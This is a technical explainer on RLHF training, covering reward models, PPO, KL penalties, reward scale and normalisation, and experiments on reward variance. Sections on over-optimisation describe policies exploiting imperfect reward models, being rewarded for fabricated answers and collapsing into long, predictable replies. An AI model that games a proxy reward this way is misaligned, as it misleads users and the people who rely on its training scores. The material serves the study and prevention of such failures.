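# Reward scale and training stability in RLHF: why PPO is fragile and how direct preference losses avoid reward normalisation

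## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second network learns from those comparisons to score answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The method suits tasks where a person can recognise a good answer but cannot write a rule that defines one. The reinforcement learning step has a reputation for fragility, and part of the problem comes from the numerical size and zero point of the scores.

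RLHF is one part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other post-training, answers in two sentences.

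The method began with robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices and trained an agent on it. With 700 comparisons, their simulated robots did nearly as well as robots that had access to the true reward. The researchers normalised the learned reward to zero mean and a constant standard deviation, because comparisons leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined". A choice between two clips shows which is better but not where zero lies. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and added a penalty for drifting from the original network. In *Training language models to follow instructions with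 human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT from GPT-3. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Three stages and one example

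*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reprints a prompt from a set of human comparisons that can serve as an example for all three stages. A user who likes to have guests asks for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. Answer A admits to needing more information and asks whether the dish is for breakfast and whether it should be sweet or savoury. Answer B confidently but inaccurately describes kleicha as a porridge of rice and semolina, and offers to point to an article. The human labeller preferred answer A.

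Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the language model trains to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, and later stages measure how far the policy has moved from it.

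The next stage produces the reward model. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to each prompt, and labellers say which they prefer. They compare answers because scoring them is harder. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer is replaced by a single linear layer that produces one number, $r(x,y)$, for the prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

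To get from choices to numbers, RLHF assumes the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.2 and answer B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, and the prediction is that 73% of labellers would choose A. A difference of 2 would stand for 88%, a difference of 3 for 95%. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that people actually made, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

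$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the last stage the policy answers fresh prompts, for which nobody has written or labelled anything, and the reward model scores the answers. The aim is a high average reward, less a charge for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

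Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers that the policy produces. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to give answer A, the log-ratio for that answer is about 3 nats, and with β = 0.1, 0.3 is subtracted from its reward.

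Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### What the comparisons fix and what they leave open

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to both rewards leaves it unchanged. The added constant can differ between prompts, so the loss doesn't determine the reward offset for any prompt. Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The offset must still be set before reinforcement learning starts. For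 InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a constant to the reward that gave the labellers' demonstrations a mean score of zero.

The loss fixes the reward scale, the factor that multiplies all rewards, in log-odds of preference. Suppose the model gives one answer a 73% chance of being preferred to another. Doubling every reward raises that to 88%, and if labellers really split 73 to 27 on such pairs, the loss gets worse. A reward difference therefore has a definite meaning as long as the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the model fits well. Christiano and colleagues call the scale "arbitrary" because the predictor is only used to compare two sums, and multiplying rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the order of any two answers. They rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games.

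Differences in reward are log-odds in theory, but the scale of a trained reward model's outputs depends on its data and on how long it trained. Noisy labels shrink that scale. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each labeller would pick the better answer about 84% of the time, and the best-fitting reward difference would be about 1.6. If labellers agreed 95% of the time, the difference would rise to about 3.6, even though the same answers would be better.

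Long training, by contrast, increases the scale of the rewards when the labels are clear-cut. On a pair that the reward model already orders correctly, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens and never quite reaches zero, so further steps keep widening the gap. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, does not reflect this because it depends only on the sign of each difference. The experiments of Zheng and colleagues are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Their reward models reached nearly their final accuracy after 200 of 1,000 training steps, yet PPO runs that started from the 200-step model went badly. A difference in reward scale could explain that, but so could other effects of stopping training early.

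### PPO step by step

The last stage needs reinforcement learning because an answer is a string of discrete tokens, and gradients cannot pass from its score back through the sampling into the policy. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token.

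Each round begins with a batch of prompts, and the policy samples an answer to each. The reward model reads the complete answer and gives its one score at the last token. Every earlier token earns nothing from it. The KL penalty, by contrast, falls on each token as it comes:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

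Summed over the answer, these give the score minus β times the log-ratio, whose average is the objective above.

With the whole score arriving at the end, PPO has to work out which tokens deserve credit for it. A further network, the critic (or value function), predicts the return from each point in the answer, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come. Write its prediction as $V(s_t)$. The advantage is how much better things turned out than the critic predicted, and the usual estimate builds it from one-step surprises:

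$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that come later; Ziegler and colleagues set it to 1, which counts them in full. The parameter λ controls how much the advantage estimate depends on the critic. At λ = 0, the estimate uses the reward for one token and the critic's prediction for the rest, so it includes the critic's errors. Setting λ to 1 replaces that prediction with the rewards that actually followed, which are noisy. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 for the kleicha prompt, the policy's answer scores 1.1, and its penalties come to 0.1. With γ and λ both at 1, the advantage of the first token is 1.1 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and training should make that token more likely. Subtracting the critic's prediction as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged but removes much of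 the noise.

Next comes the update of the policy. PPO usually makes several passes over the same batch (Ziegler and colleagues made four), and meanwhile the policy moves away from the version that sampled the answers. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of the new probability of a token to its probability under that older version. PPO maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clip}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

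With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising the token's probability on this batch stops increasing the objective once the token has become 20% more likely. The minimum matters when an update has made such a token less likely. If the ratio has dropped to 0.7, the clipped term alone would give no gradient, because it is constant at 0.8 times the advantage. The minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient raises the probability again.

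Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but relative to different models. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within a round from the version that sampled the batch, which changes every round. The KL penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model, which stays fixed. Even if each round's step is small, the policy can still end up very far from the reference model over a run.

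Finally, the critic trains on its own errors, with $\hat{R}_t$ for the return that followed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{critic}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[(V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2\big]$$

The reward scale affects the algorithm through the advantage and the critic's target, which are both in units of reward, whereas ε has no units.

RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory at once. The policy and the critic are trained, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. Zheng and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and started the critic from the reward model. Starting the critic this way is common, and it makes the critic depend on the reward model's quality. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model at the larger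 size could be unstable, which made it a poorer starting point for the critic.

### Divergence and over-optimisation

People who call RLHF "unstable" may mean one of two problems. The first is a failure of optimisation, in which the updates run out of control or the result depends on the random seed. Ziegler and colleagues report a mild case, in which runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, making them hard to compare. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that training their robots on learned rewards was less stable than training them on the true rewards, though about as good on average. Rafailov and colleagues offer an explanation. Each prompt has a reward offset that does not affect the best policy, but the gradient can be very noisy unless a baseline removes the offset, and the critic that should supply the baseline can be hard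 to train. Their analysis is theoretical, and they were proposing a rival method. They identify a possible source of noise but do not measure how much it affects real runs.

In reward over-optimisation, the reward-model score rises while quality as judged by people stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Over-optimisation can happen even when the optimiser works perfectly, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement. On the kleicha prompt, for example, the reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained wrongly scored the porridge answer above the honest request for more information. Training on such scores rewards a policy for making things up.

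*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by replacing the human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model and training an ordinary reward model on its labels. As a policy trained against the ordinary model moved away from its starting point, its gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence. The set-up is synthetic, but it allows the true reward to be known at every step.

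Instability and over-optimisation look quite different in the usual training metrics. In the plain PPO runs of Zheng and colleagues, the training losses converged smoothly and the reward rose, yet neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The policy had undergone pattern collapse, meaning it had settled into a few fixed, high-scoring ways of answering, which in this case were long and highly predictable. Zheng and colleagues discuss this collapse together with PPO's instability and attribute the algorithm's sensitivity to over-optimisation, so the literature does not always distinguish the two terms.

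Over-optimisation also occurs without PPO, which is a good reason to treat it separately from problems with PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods of the DPO family, which have neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The curve from the earlier work, $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, described the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

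## What happens in PPO when the reward is rescaled or shifted

Multiplying every reward in a PPO run by a constant changes which policy is best. Adding a constant does not, but either change can affect how closely PPO approaches the best policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) separates these two effects. The reward and the KL coefficient define a target distribution over answers, and the optimiser then adjusts the policy to approximate it. A run can therefore go wrong because the target is bad or because the policy doesn't get close enough to it.

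### The best policy for a given reward and β

For a prompt $x$, the target is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words, take the probability of each answer under the reference model, multiply it by the exponential of its reward over β, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues give a short proof that no other policy does better on the KL-penalised objective, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it. Write the objective for one prompt and take β outside:

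$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The last step substitutes $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$ for the numerator. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

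Adding a constant $b(x)$ to every reward for the prompt multiplies each answer's weight and the sum $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $\exp(b(x)/\beta)$. The factor cancels, so the offset doesn't affect the best policy.

Multiplying the reward by $c$ changes the best policy because the exponent becomes $cr/\beta$, which is the same as $r$ divided by $\beta/c$. Training on rewards ten times as large therefore has the same best policy as training on the original rewards with a tenth of the KL coefficient. This means β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward. Two teams that both report β = 0.1 may be using penalties of very different strength if their reward models produce outputs on different scales.

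Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores 1 higher than the other. The odds in favour of the better answer are then $\exp(1/\beta)$. At β = 1, the better answer gets 73% of the probability, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.11 nats. At β = 0.1, or at β = 1 with the reward multiplied by 10, the better answer gets 99.995%, and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, just under ln 2, the maximum possible here.

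The 73% is also the share of labellers who would prefer the better answer under the Bradley-Terry model. With an accurate reward model and β = 1, the policy would choose between two such answers in the same proportions as the labellers. If the reward were multiplied by ten, the policy would almost always give the better answer, even though about one in four labellers would prefer the other.

The effect of scale is easier to see with a rare answer. Suppose the higher-scoring answer has a probability of only 1 in 1,000 under the reference model. At β = 1 the best policy gives it 0.27%, and at β = 0.1 it gives it 96%. If the reward model overrated that answer, the larger scale has turned a mistake the policy would rarely make into its usual reply. As the scale grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and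 note that it would happen even with a perfect reward model.

### Score against penalty during a run

PPO starts from the reference model, where every log-ratio and therefore the penalty is zero, so the score alone drives the first updates. The penalty grows as the policy moves away, until the score minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every answer and shifting probability between answers can no longer increase the objective. Multiplying the reward by 10 makes the differences in log-ratio at this balance 10 times larger.

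Many runs stop long before the policy reaches $\pi^*$. The policy's final distance from the reference model then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β, and the formula for $\pi^*$ indicates only the direction in which the policy moves. A reward scale that is too large may go unnoticed in a short run and become a problem in a longer one.

The KL penalty can also come to outweigh the reward later in training, even if the reward dominated at first. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes runs on tasks with automatically checkable answers that stalled after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence from a fixed reference model had come to dominate the objective. Neither the reward scale nor β had changed. ProRL, a method for prolonging such runs, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the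 policy.

Multiplying both the reward and β by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the whole objective by $c$ and leaves the best policy unchanged. An ideal optimiser would follow the same path as before, but PPO may not, and any difference comes entirely from the algorithm and its implementation.

### Gradient size, whitening and Adam

Each token's contribution to the policy gradient is proportional to its advantage. Multiplying the reward, β and the critic's predictions by $c$ multiplies every advantage by $c$, and therefore the gradient too. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as multiplying the policy's learning rate by $c$.

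Clipping gives PPO only limited protection against a change in reward scale. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every probability ratio equals 1 at the start of a round, so the first step follows the unclipped objective. The size of that step depends on the objective's gradient, which is proportional to the advantages. In their measurements on a simulated humanoid robot, the largest ratio consistently exceeded the clipping limit of 1 + ε.

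*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) shows how an oversized step can make PPO lose a good policy, using a toy task with one continuous action, a reward of about 1 in a narrow interval and pure noise elsewhere. The policy quickly found the interval, but jumped out of it around the tenth iteration and did not return. Clipping cannot pull the policy back, because it removes the gradient once a ratio has overshot its limit. Part of the failure came from the Gaussian action distribution, which language models do not use, and Hsu and colleagues set a high learning rate so that the failure would appear quickly. However, clipping does not bound the size of a single step in language models either.

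Two common components cancel a constant multiplier. Whitening divides the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation, so $c$ drops out before the gradient is computed. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{Adam}}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and the last term is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $c$, and the step stays the same. With either component in place, a constant factor in the advantages barely affects the policy's steps.

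Neither component restores the balance between the score and the KL penalty. The advantage already contains both, and whitening divides them by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. If the reward is multiplied by 10 and β is left unchanged, PPO will still train towards the more extreme policy, even with whitening.

Reward scale can also affect the policy through gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a threshold. In the standard implementation that Engstrom and colleagues examined, the threshold is 0.5 and applies to the policy's and the critic's gradients taken together. If the policy's gradient has length 0.3 and the critic's 0.4, their combined length is 0.5 and no clipping occurs. If a larger reward scale raises the critic's gradient to 4 while whitening holds the policy's at 0.3, clipping shrinks both by a factor of eight, and the policy's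 falls to 0.037. Adam would eventually compensate for a constant shrinkage, but this one varies from batch to batch with the critic's error.

Adam also adapts slowly to changes in gradient scale, because at its usual setting the average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps. If the policy starts producing a style of answer that scores much higher and the advantages triple, Adam's steps can be up to three times as large until that average adjusts.

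Whitening reacts within one batch, but when all the answers in a batch score about the same, it divides by a small number and scales noise up into a full-size update. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, relay a similar objection from the developers of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses one set of settings for many tasks. DreamerV3 divides by the spread of the returns between their 5th and 95th percentiles, and only when that spread exceeds 1.

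Whitening has had mixed results in experiments. Hsu and colleagues found that it improved PPO on some simulated robots and hurt it on others. The standard deviation of the advantages fell quickly and then flattened on some tasks and rose gradually on others, so dividing by it changed the effective step size during training in an unplanned way. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several forms of normalisation in PPO and found that better performance came with greater sensitivity to the other hyperparameters. Subtracting the mean and rescaling within each minibatch improved performance more than it increased sensitivity, while the two percentile-based methods increased sensitivity more than they improved performance.

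### Why an offset adds noise

Take two equally likely answers with rewards of 11 and 10, and let a single parameter $\theta$ be the log-odds of the better one. Raising $\theta$ makes the better answer more likely. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the worse. Without a baseline, each sampled answer contributes its reward times that derivative:

| Sampled answer | Reward | Gradient without baseline | Gradient with baseline 10.5 |
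|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Worse | 10 | −5.0 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mean gradient is the same in both columns. Without the baseline, a single sample gives a gradient about 20 times too large, and half the time it points the wrong way. Because both rewards are positive, the policy becomes more likely to repeat whichever answer it sampled. It would take 441 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean. With a baseline of 10.5, every sample gives exactly the right gradient.

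*MMR1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for models that handle images and text, states that the mean reward for a prompt gives the smallest variance of any baseline that depends only on the prompt. Strictly, the best such baseline is a weighted mean, with each reward weighted by the squared length of its gradient. The two gradients in the example have equal lengths, so the plain mean is the best baseline there.

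Subtracting one mean for a whole batch doesn't solve the problem if the offset differs between prompts. Suppose one prompt's answers score 11 and 10 and another's score 1 and 0. The batch mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 5. After whitening, both answers to the first prompt have advantages near +1 and both answers to the second have advantages near −1. The difference between the good and bad answers to each prompt is only 0.2, whereas it would be 2 if the offsets were equal. In PPO, the critic is meant to remove the prompt-specific part of the reward.

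### What the critic does with a larger reward

Rescaling the reward rescales the returns the critic has to predict. For the same relative error, multiplying the returns by $c$ multiplies the squared loss by $c^2$. A critic that is off by 10% has a loss of 0.01 when returns are near 1 and a loss of 1 when they are near 10, so critic losses from two runs are comparable only if the reward scales match.

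The more serious problem occurs early, before the critic has adjusted. Suppose it predicts a return of 0.4 and the policy samples an answer that scores 0.3 and incurs 0.1 in penalties. The advantage is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2, so PPO makes the answer less likely. If the reward and β are multiplied by 10 but the critic is unchanged, the advantage becomes 3 − 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, and PPO reinforces an answer that is worse than expected. The critic should now predict 4, and until it does, the amount by which its prediction falls short is added to the advantage.

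Adam doesn't help the critic with a rescaled reward as it does the policy. It keeps the critic's steps roughly the same size, but when the reward is multiplied by ten, the critic's predictions have to change by ten times as much.

A critic initialised from the reward model starts with predictions on roughly the right scale. If someone rescales or shifts the reward after training the reward model but doesn't adjust the critic, those predictions no longer match the reward. For example, dividing only the scores by 5 makes the critic's initial predictions about five times too large. Applying the same scaling and shift to the critic's output layer avoids the mismatch.

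*S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that when the critic's predictions barely follow the reward, as is common early in training, most of the variance in the advantages comes from the reward, and PPO becomes more sensitive to its clipping range and KL constraint. The paper derives this from the formula for the variance of a difference and does not test it separately. It also claims that earlier tokens are affected more, but this doesn't follow from the formula, because with a discount factor of 1 the reward contributes the same variance at every token.

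Some implementations also limit how far the critic can move in one round. This is value clipping, and Engstrom and colleagues give its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{critic}} = \max\Big[(V - \hat{R})^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V,\, V_{\mathrm{old}} - \epsilon,\, V_{\mathrm{old}} + \epsilon) - \hat{R}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction from before the update. The code uses the same ε as for the probability ratios, typically 0.2. Because predictions are in units of reward, how restrictive this limit is depends on the reward scale. Suppose the old prediction is 0 and the return is 10. Once the new prediction passes 0.2, the second term is larger and constant, so the gradient vanishes. A single update may overshoot 0.2, but if the prediction moves by about 0.2 per round, the critic needs about 50 rounds to reach its target. With rewards a hundredth of the size, the return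 is 0.1 and value clipping never takes effect.

The same code usually clips each reward to a fixed range, either -5 to 5 or -10 to 10. If the rewards are large enough, very good answers and fairly good ones end up with the same clipped reward.

Reward scale also affects training when the policy and the critic share layers, as in implementations that add a second output to the language model. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Whitening the advantages keeps the policy's loss at a steady scale, but the critic's loss grows with the rewards. If the rewards are multiplied by $c$, the critic's gradient in the shared layers grows by a factor of $c$ at first, because the errors are $c$ times as large. The factor can approach $c^2$ once the weights of the critic's output layer have also grown to produce larger predictions. Adam normalises only the combined gradient, so updates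 to the shared layers increasingly favour predicting returns over generating text. Separate networks avoid this conflict unless their gradients are clipped together. With shared layers, changing the reward scale means retuning the weight on the critic's loss.

### Evidence from simulated robots and games

Most direct tests of reward scaling come from simulated robots and video games, where the true reward is known and runs take little compute. Engstrom and colleagues studied adjustments that appear in PPO's code but barely in the paper that introduced it. One of these, reward scaling, divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. They trained two simulated robots with all 16 combinations of four adjustments: reward scaling, value clipping, network initialisation and a decaying learning rate. For each combination, they chose the best learning rate from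 a grid and used five random seeds. Reward scaling, initialisation and the decaying learning rate each had a marked effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest rewards. They did not single out value clipping in this way.

They then compared full versions of the algorithm, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. The mean rewards were:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
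| PPO with the code-level adjustments | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| The adjustments without ratio clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| Ratio clipping without the adjustments | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |

The adjustments raised PPO's reward by 17 to 20%. On all three robots, removing them hurt performance more than removing the clipping that defines PPO, although the two results were close on Walker2d. The table doesn't isolate the effect of reward scaling, because the bottom row omits all the adjustments at once.

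Hsu and colleagues isolated the effect of reward scale by replacing the running standard deviation with a constant factor, which worked just as well. On Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, scaling the rewards more than doubled the average reward compared with leaving them unscaled. That gain is far larger than the one in the table, perhaps because Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for the version without adjustments. Retuning other settings may therefore repair some of the harm from a bad reward scale.

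Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that the constant factor brings the rewards into line with the critic's initial predictions. Without scaling, the advantages had a lumpy distribution over the first 100 steps, which they attribute to raw rewards overwhelming the predictions. Scaling smoothed the distribution, most of all on the tasks where it also improved performance. They leave open whether a better initial critic would make scaling unnecessary. The advantages had already been normalised, so normalising them evidently does not make the reward scale irrelevant.

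Sullivan and colleagues tested much larger differences in scale. They trained PPO on 57 Atari games, in which the highest possible score ranges from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The usual practice is to cut each reward off at 1, and without that cut-off a single set of PPO settings did far worse. Several techniques from DreamerV3 together recovered most of the loss. By far the most useful one left the rewards alone and changed only what the critic had to predict, replacing each return $R$ with

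$$\mathrm{symlog}(R) = \mathrm{sign}(R)\,\ln(|R| + 1)$$

This compresses a return of 89 million to about 18 and hardly changes returns near zero. The size of the gain from changing the critic's target suggests that the critic was the main bottleneck. The same transformation made PPO slightly worse on games with the cut-off and on 35 control tasks with returns between 0 and 1,000, so extra methods for handling scale can hurt when rewards are already on a sensible scale.

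PPO also struggled with unscaled rewards in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which used it to adjust a parameter of a genetic algorithm while the algorithm ran. PPO improved for about 40,000 steps and then stagnated without finding a good policy, even though the set-up always normalised the advantages. The researchers then tried reward scaling as a remedy.

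Older studies of DDPG, a different algorithm that trains a deterministic policy through a critic that scores actions, are less clear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that rescaling the reward had large effects, but they were inconsistent across tasks and scaling factors, and adding layer normalisation to the networks changed them. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found no improvement from rescaling DDPG's rewards on two simulated robots. The best scale evidently depends on the network and the rest of the algorithm.

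These effects may not be the same size in language models. A robot receives a reward at every step, often for hundreds of steps, and its critic starts from random weights. In RLHF, one score arrives at the end of the response, reward models rarely produce scores that differ by factors of a million, and the critic usually starts from a trained network. The mechanisms are the same, but a badly scaled reward in RLHF is more likely to cause problems by being too large or too small relative to the KL penalty, which none of the robot experiments included.

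### Reward variance and the speed of training

A reward can also differ too little between the answers that a policy actually gives. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward over a policy's answers to a single prompt. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every likely answer, the policy gradient is close to zero, however accurately the model ranks them. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

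$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the length of the answers and the network. The variance is that of the starting policy. The proof has to rule out the possibility that a tiny gradient grows quickly once training begins, and it does so by showing that the higher derivatives are tiny as well.

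Multiplying the reward by 8 multiplies this variance by 64 and, with everything else fixed, cuts the bound to a quarter. But the theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, without whitening or Adam, so the smaller bound doesn't necessarily mean faster training in practice. If β grows along with the reward, the effect is the same as raising the learning rate, which whitening or Adam would undo. If β stays the same, training pushes the policy toward a more extreme target. The useful variance is how far apart the rewards of likely answers to the same prompt are, relative to the overall spread of rewards, and multiplying by a constant can't change that ratio.

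Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They used a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained five smaller ones on its preferences, varying the share of training answers that came from the initial policy. They made a sixth, perfectly accurate reward model by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order. They then trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on each reward, using RLOO instead of PPO. RLOO has no critic and computes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt.

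The five ordinary reward models ranked pairs of the starting policy's answers correctly only 59 to 66% of the time, but their reward variance was between 0.31 and 0.63. The perfectly accurate model had a reward variance of 0.11, and training on it raised the ground truth reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. Even training directly on the ground truth reward, which had a variance of 0.26, raised that reward less over the first couple of epochs than training on an imperfect reward model.

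After one epoch, the correlation between variance and the increase in training reward was 0.98. The correlation with the increase in ground truth reward was 0.83, and averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they illustrate the theorem better than they measure how much variance matters in practice. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy correlated negatively with improvement in their collection of reward models but need not do so in others.

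High reward variance can be harmful when the reward model is inaccurate, because the policy then moves faster in the wrong direction. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy on a standard benchmark and the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the ground-truth reward. In longer runs on a substitute reward, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

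The reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates one language model's answers well may barely distinguish another's, and in these experiments the best reward model changed with the starting policy. A score on a fixed benchmark does not measure this, so it is worth sampling several answers per prompt from the starting policy and checking how much their rewards vary. Offsets that differ between prompts can hide a lack of separation, because they increase the standard deviation of the whole batch without changing the differences between answers to the same prompt.

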